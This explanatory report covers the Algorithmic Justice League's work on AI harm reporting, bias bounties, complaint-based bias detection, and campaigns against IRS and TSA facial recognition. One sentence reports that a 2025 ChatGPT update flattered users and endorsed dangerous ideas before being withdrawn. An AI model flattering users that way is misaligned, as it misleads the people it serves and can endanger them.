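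These are sensible conditions, but a company that met them all would give up much of its control over what the public learns. Few companies have shown interest. Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five organizations that had offered them, all American. Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would offer them in 2022. Kucenko and colleagues also describe a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties. Participants wanted communities to own the schemes, and worried that reporting a harm could expose someone's sexuality or gender identity against their will. Community ownership is close to community-led design, and further from a normal bounty than any option AJL listed.

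### What AJL built

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) has an online form where people can describe "algorithmic/AI harms, biases, or triumphs". Every answer is optional, and AJL promises a reply within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 at weekends. It says it will use the reports to help create more inclusive content and strengthen its advocacy. A teacher who filled in the form could expect a reply and perhaps publicity, but the form doesn't offer a lawyer or a way to make the school respond.

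CRASH's prototypes are harder to trace. On its project page, AJL still says CRASH "will prototype and iterate" systems for redress, and it gives no count of reports received, people referred or cases resolved. AJL may have done such work without publishing it, and people who report harm have good reasons for privacy. But without even a total, outsiders can't judge whether the reporting side of CRASH helped anyone. The bounty report, the project's best-documented product, deals mainly with what researchers and companies should do.

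### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Researchers outside AJL have since developed the security model further. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes harm reporting in AI as ad hoc and contrasts it with software security, where a finder, the company and sometimes a neutral coordinator follow an established process. By 2026 there were many places to send a report, and it was hard to choose among them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three let people report anonymously, which would matter to anyone complaining about software their employer uses.

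Their solution, FLARE-AI, is a single form for reporting flaws. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to send. The form then shows only the questions that apply, six of which are compulsory. Reporters can download the finished report or send it at once to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

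This would save a lot of work for a researcher who has found one flaw in several companies' chatbots, but it would help the teacher less. The form's recipients don't include the lawyers, journalists and community organizers on CRASH's list. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need details such as the model's version, which a teacher is unlikely to know. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while designing the form, including 14 academics and 9 people from AI developers, but their list has no category for people harmed by AI. They tested early versions with security researchers, who reported flaws they had found themselves.

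### Turning complaints into evidence

Another line of work deals with evidence, the teacher's second step. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using individual complaints to find out whether a system harms some groups more than others. Raji, a former CRASH fellow, co-wrote the paper.

The researchers compare a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system has dealt with. Suppose teachers over 50 are 20 percent of the teachers a tool has rated and 35 percent of those who complain. They are overrepresented by a factor of 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. Because older teachers might just complain more readily, the researchers divide this factor by the largest difference in readiness they consider plausible. If older teachers make at most 25 percent more complaints per actual harm than the average, their rate of harm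 is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This result depends on the 25 percent figure, which the researchers can't get from the complaints themselves.

Small numbers can also mislead, especially if someone checks the figures after every complaint and for many groups. To account for this, one version of the test uses an imaginary gambler for each group. The gambler starts with a dollar and, before each new complaint, bets that the group is overrepresented. If it isn't, the gambler will probably never get rich. The test raises an alarm only when a gambler's money has grown by a large enough factor. For 29 groups and at most a 10 percent chance of any false alarm, that factor is 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290.

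Dai and colleagues tried this on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With the threshold at twice a group's expected share, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. That is fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also used real mortgage data from 2019 with simulated complaints from rejected applicants. When applicants in better financial health complained more often, the test needed an average of 638 complaints at a threshold of 1.2, and more than 16,000 at 1.8.

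A single school district is unlikely to dismiss 638 teachers over a rating, so the method suits large systems such as national lenders or widely used hiring software. If two groups are equally harmed, it also finds the larger one first. This puts small groups at a disadvantage, as Twitter's contest did, though here the cause is a shortage of data rather than a judge's decision. Still, this is the most useful of all these proposals to harmed people, because discrimination lawsuits often start with one person and need evidence about many.

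Somebody still has to collect the complaints and act on them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that whoever runs a reporting system should tie particular patterns in the reports to particular actions. For example, a nonprofit could collect complaints about a bank's loan algorithm to prepare a discrimination case. They knew of no such system for AI in mainstream use as of June 2026. Complaints on social media sometimes serve the same purpose informally. In April 2025 users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it in about a week. But that fault affected a huge number of people and produced funny screenshots. Social media would probably be less help to a teacher with an unfair rating, which affects fewer people and gives them nothing funny to share.

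Lawmakers have so far done more to get information to regulators than to get redress for individuals. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities. Articles 85 and 87 also provide for reports from individuals, but a right to complain to a regulator does not entitle someone to get a job back. The Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice. In the United States, President Biden ordered the health department in 2023 to set up a central record of AI incidents that cause harm, including through bias, but his successor revoked the order.

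## What part did Costanza-Chock play in campaigns on facial recognition and AI law?

In January 2022, AJL joined a campaign against a plan by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to require a face scan from people who wanted to use its online services. Buolamwini was AJL's main public voice in the campaign. Costanza-Chock's documented part is smaller. As Director of Research and Design, they commented for AJL when the IRS backed down.

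### The selfie requirement

In 2021 the IRS hired ID.me, a Virginia company that checks people's identities online, under a contract worth $86 million, according to The Next Web's *The campaign against IRS use of facial recognition is a model* (2022). Taxpayers would need an ID.me account, identity documents and a selfie taken with a smartphone or webcam, ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that November. The process would become mandatory in summer 2022, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS backs away from facial recognition*. People could still file and pay their taxes without it, but they would need it to see a tax transcript or confirm a payment online.

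The IRS had good reason to worry about impostors. During the pandemic, thieves had taken tens of billions of dollars from US states by claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names, and about 30 states had turned to ID.me to screen applicants. But Krebs on Security (2022) reported that many legitimate applicants couldn't complete ID.me's checks and had their benefits delayed or denied.

In the Atlantic article *The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition*, Buolamwini accused ID.me of misleading the public about its technology. Face verification compares a face with one stored image, as when someone unlocks a phone, while face identification searches for a face among many, as when police compare security footage with mug shots. ID.me had defined "facial recognition" as identification only, which let the company present its own product as something else.

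In January 2022 ID.me said that it did not use one-to-many matching, which it called "more complex and problematic". About a week later its chief executive, Blake Hall, admitted that it did. The company used Amazon's Rekognition software to search for each new selfie among those of earlier applicants, to catch people applying under several names. According to Axios' *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition*, Hall apologized after an employee complained internally that the company was "doing one thing and saying another". The news site CyberScoop later reported that the searches dated from February 2021, and that ID.me had advised state officials to stress the difference between one-to-one and one-to-many matching.

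### Why the kind of matching mattered

Searching for a face among many photos gives the software more chances to make a mistake than comparing it with one photo. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If it compares a selfie with one passport photo, an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If it compares the selfie with photos of 100,000 earlier applicants, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5 percent, assuming the comparisons are independent. A company can set a stricter threshold for searches, but the software will then miss more of the real duplicates.

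A false match in verification harms the account holder by letting an impostor in, whereas a false match in ID.me's search made an honest applicant look like a fraudster. Hall said that the search flagged only a tiny fraction of selfies, and that the people flagged could still prove who they were.

ID.me also said that it used the search to prevent fraud, not to verify identity. Olga Akselrod, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, called this "a distinction without a difference", according to Biometric Update's *ITIF, former DHS exec push back on criticisms of facial recognition use*. She had a point, since applicants flagged by the search had to go through a further check with a human agent.

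### Who made the IRS back down?

On January 29, AJL, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other organizations launched a petition against the plan. By then the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, was already considering changes, as Fight for the Future's *Grassroots pressure from rights groups mounts as Treasury considers other options* (2022) acknowledges. On February 3, Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee complained in writing to the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, according to Thomson Reuters' *Under Pressure from Congress, The IRS won’t use Facial Recognition*. The next day, IRS officials told members of Congress that they were actively considering an option without facial recognition.

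On February 7 Senator Ron Wyden and four House Democrats sent letters asking the IRS to stop using facial recognition. Hours later the IRS announced that it would "transition away" from the technology. Common Dreams (2022) gives the fullest account of these events, including the meetings on Capitol Hill.

In comments The Next Web published two days after the announcement, Costanza-Chock gave much of the credit to "Dr Buolamwini and other Black women" who had exposed the risks of facial recognition. They also called for a strong federal law on algorithmic accountability, and said that people with "lived experience of harm" could win one by organizing.

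The first comment has some support. Wyden objected in his letter that facial recognition is often biased against people of color, women and older people, and *Gender Shades* had helped make that argument familiar. But the order of events makes it impossible to single out one cause. The petition and the February letters from Congress came too late to have started the Treasury's rethink. Earlier criticism from campaigners and the press may have started it, and Hall's admission made the plan harder to defend. Rettig said only that the agency understood "the concerns that have been raised".

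Campaigners naturally credited the campaign for the IRS's decision. *IRS Was Wrong to Give In to Hysteria* (2022), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, also credited it. That is more telling because ITIF thought the decision was a mistake, though it had its own reason to describe the IRS as giving in to pressure instead of evidence.

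The IRS case is weaker support for Costanza-Chock's claim about organizing. Getting an agency to change a procedure is much easier than getting Congress to pass a law, and this campaign did not produce a law. Established advocacy groups ran it, with help from researchers and reporters. The plan also affected taxpayers of every kind, so politicians in both parties had reason to object. Smaller groups, such as the people the airport body scanner flags, can't count on support from both parties when they are harmed.

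### The case for the selfie

ITIF argued that the privacy objection was vague. It said the IRS already holds people's most sensitive financial information and routinely shares it with contractors under strict rules. It also said that faces aren't secret, and that ID.me's "liveness check" would stop a thief from using a photo found online. Finally, ITIF pointed to government tests in which the best algorithms, including one that ID.me used, were highly accurate for most groups.

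Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, argued in The Washington Post that Wyden's proposal for the government to hire more people to check identities would give taxpayers worse service at a higher price. He cited studies in which people with exceptional skill at recognizing faces were 81 percent accurate, while automated systems were 95 percent accurate.

On bias, ITIF said that a false positive (the software matches two different people) doesn't lock anyone out. A false negative (it fails to match two photos of the same person) can, but the person can usually take another selfie. Critics often overlook this distinction, which holds for verification but not for the search that Hall had admitted to two weeks before, where a false positive is what causes trouble for an honest applicant. The differences between groups are also largest for false positives. Buolamwini (2024), in *Civil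 Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, cited a government test in which a leading algorithm falsely matched West African women aged 65 and over more than 3,000 times as often as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. The ratio is so large partly because the software rarely made mistakes about the men, but the women's rate was also 15 times the average.

Campaigners also had privacy arguments that didn't depend on the technology's accuracy. In *IRS Ends Plan to Force Individuals to Submit to Face Verification* (2022), EPIC objected that ID.me would have kept people's data for at least seven years and that the IRS had made no meaningful privacy assessment. People can't replace their faces after a data breach the way they can replace a password. A commentary by the Algorithmic Justice League, listed in its *Our Library*, adds that people who used ID.me gave up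 their right to join a class action against the company.

Their main objection was to coercion. Fight for the Future argued that nobody should have to hand over biometric data to get an essential public service. Better software wouldn't answer this objection. It is close to Costanza-Chock's view that imposing a system on people without their consent is itself a harm. But Baker's point about cost still holds, because someone has to pay for the alternative.

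### The IRS still uses ID.me

The IRS made facial recognition optional. On February 21, 2022, it began letting people prove their identity in a live video interview, without biometric data. They could still choose to use a selfie, and the IRS (2022) promised to delete the images. It also said it would work toward introducing Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, after that year's filing deadline. EPIC's Jeramie Scott wanted the agency to stop using facial recognition immediately, arguing that offering it suggests to people that it is safe.

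Login.gov took much longer than planned. In late 2023 the IRS chose ID.me for a trial of free online tax filing, saying that no other available vendor met the required federal security standard. Biometric Update's *US tax office chooses ID.me over Login.gov for digital ID pilot* reports that the agency that runs Login.gov had allegedly told other agencies that its service met the standard when it didn't. AJL ran another campaign, No Case/No Face, to hold the IRS to its promise.

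Around the end of 2025 the Treasury gave ID.me a new agreement worth about $1 billion over roughly five years, as Biometric Update's *US Treasury awards ID.me $1B five-year contract* reported. In May 2026 the IRS proposed keeping taxpayers' face scans for longer so that fraud investigators could use them. Biometric Update's *IRS proposal could turn taxpayer facial verification into long-term fraud database* contrasts this with the IRS's 2022 promise to delete the scans soon after verification.

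The White House has since taken the opposite approach, with Vought (2026), in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, ordering agencies to make Login.gov the default. Agencies may offer another service only where Login.gov can't meet a need or where dropping the other service would burden many users. Yet in October 2026 the Treasury began requiring ID.me for its savings bond website. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*, reports that Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and asked why the IRS hadn't stopped using ID.me, as it said in 2022 that it would.

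Most taxpayers can now choose between the two services. But the IRS directs people to ID.me if they live abroad, have no smartphone or tablet with a camera, or have a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number, as many immigrants do. In 2022 campaigners had complained that ID.me would exclude people without a smartphone or a good webcam, but people without a smartphone are now among those the IRS directs to it.

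### Costanza-Chock's position on AI law

Costanza-Chock set out their own views in a signed article for the design magazine Icon in winter 2021, soon after becoming AJL's director of research and design. They wanted new laws, standards, regulatory agencies and independent third-party auditors to monitor AI systems continuously, and a requirement that those responsible for harm repair it. They complained that organizations often use AI on people without telling them. A few months later, the auditor study recommended both independent audits and telling people when AI is used on them.

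They also called for "lines we will not cross", meaning areas where using AI is unacceptable, but did not list any. The article criticizes predictive policing and criminal risk scores without proposing to ban them. Costanza-Chock's later remarks on pretrial detention suggest that they would rule out risk scores there. Almost everyone can agree that some line should exist, so naming the banned uses would have made the position clearer and easier to argue with.

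There is little sign that Costanza-Chock formally advised the federal government. The White House received 130 responses when it asked for comments on biometric technology. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Listening to the American People* lists Buolamwini, EPIC, ID.me and ITIF among the respondents, but not Costanza-Chock.

People other than Costanza-Chock wrote AJL's most detailed proposals on facial recognition. In 2020, Erik Learned-Miller, Buolamwini, Vicente Ordóñez and Jamie Morgenstern proposed a federal office, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, to categorize and govern facial recognition technologies. Costanza-Chock also wanted regulatory agencies.

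Costanza-Chock did not write the 2024 testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights. Buolamwini submitted it under her own name after Costanza-Chock had left for One Project. She argued that the government could decline to use AI that violates civil rights. She also asked for error rates broken down by combinations of race, gender, age and skin color, and for an independent auditor to check them. She believed that even flawless facial recognition would be dangerous because it would make people easier to track.

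### The airport campaign

In summer 2023 AJL began asking travelers about face scans by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security. In this campaign, later called Freedom Flyers, AJL told people they could refuse the scan and invited them to fill in a "scorecard" about what happened. The campaign was much closer than AJL's general form to the community reporting that CRASH had promised. Tawana Petty and AJL researchers supervised the interns who assembled the data.

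Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, published the results. AJL received 864 responses, and the researchers analyzed 420 that concerned TSA checks on or after March 1, 2024, the date from which TSA considered the program fully operational. These covered 91 airports. The main findings were:

- 55.5 percent saw no sign about the right to opt out, and 74 percent said they received no clear information about the program.
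- Only four people, about 1 percent, said that an officer had asked for their consent.
- Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded and 29 failed. The rest mostly weren't sure.
- Of the 174 who didn't ask, 83 didn't know that they could, 48 said the scan came before they had a chance, and 35 were uncomfortable asking or afraid of the consequences.
- 23 people said officers had given them false information, for example that the scan was mandatory or that the police would be called.

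AJL publicized the survey on its website, social media and by email, so people who dislike face scans were more likely to answer. More than half had asked to opt out, surely far above the rate among all travelers, so the percentages don't represent the flying public. The responses do show that officers at many airports failed to make travelers feel they could refuse the scan. The missing signs are notable because these respondents were more likely than most travelers to look for them. In Buolamwini's preliminary results from early 2024, more than 85 percent had reported a lack of clear signs. TSA may have improved its signs since then, or different people may have answered.

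The survey also reached people the official complaint system missed. TSA had identified only 97 complaints about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, and its complaint form had no category for them. AJL recommended halting the scans and, if Congress later approved a program, scanning only people who opt in.

Costanza-Chock isn't listed among the report's authors or in its acknowledgments, and there is no other evidence that they took part. The report also covers a different technology from the one in their own story about airport security. The scanner in Detroit measured the shape of their body without trying to identify them, while TSA's checkpoint cameras compare a traveler's face with their ID photo. A traveler who refuses the face scan can still set off a false alarm in the body scanner. Trans travelers can have trouble with the face scan too, since an old ID photo may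 no longer look like them.

For ordinary checkpoint verification, the accuracy figures support ITIF more than its critics. Buolamwini and her co-authors cite a government report in which the software failed to recognize West African travelers 0.21 percent of the time, only 1.09 times the average. The rate of false matches varied more, and was 5.36 times as high for the worst-affected group as for the least affected. At some airports, TSA also offers a faster lane where software searches for each face among the people due to travel that day, which again raises the problem of searching a large group.

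### Facial recognition in the United States now

Federal use of facial recognition has grown faster than federal law. By May 2025 TSA had more than 2,100 face-scanning devices at over 250 airports, and it planned to expand to more than 430. According to Buolamwini and colleagues, no statute prevented further expansion. In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, had removed its facial recognition rules from its website without clarifying whether they still applied. Maine, Boston and San Francisco have banned or limited some uses. According to Fight for the Future's *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025), a bill in Congress to restrict airport face scans had support from both parties in July 2025 and met heavy industry lobbying.

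Immigration agents now use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people on the street and search for their faces in several government databases. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe its use during a large enforcement operation in Minnesota in 2026 and argue that Black migrants are both more exposed to such searches and more likely to be misidentified. Agents often don't know a person's immigration status when they collect this information, so they have recorded US citizens as well.
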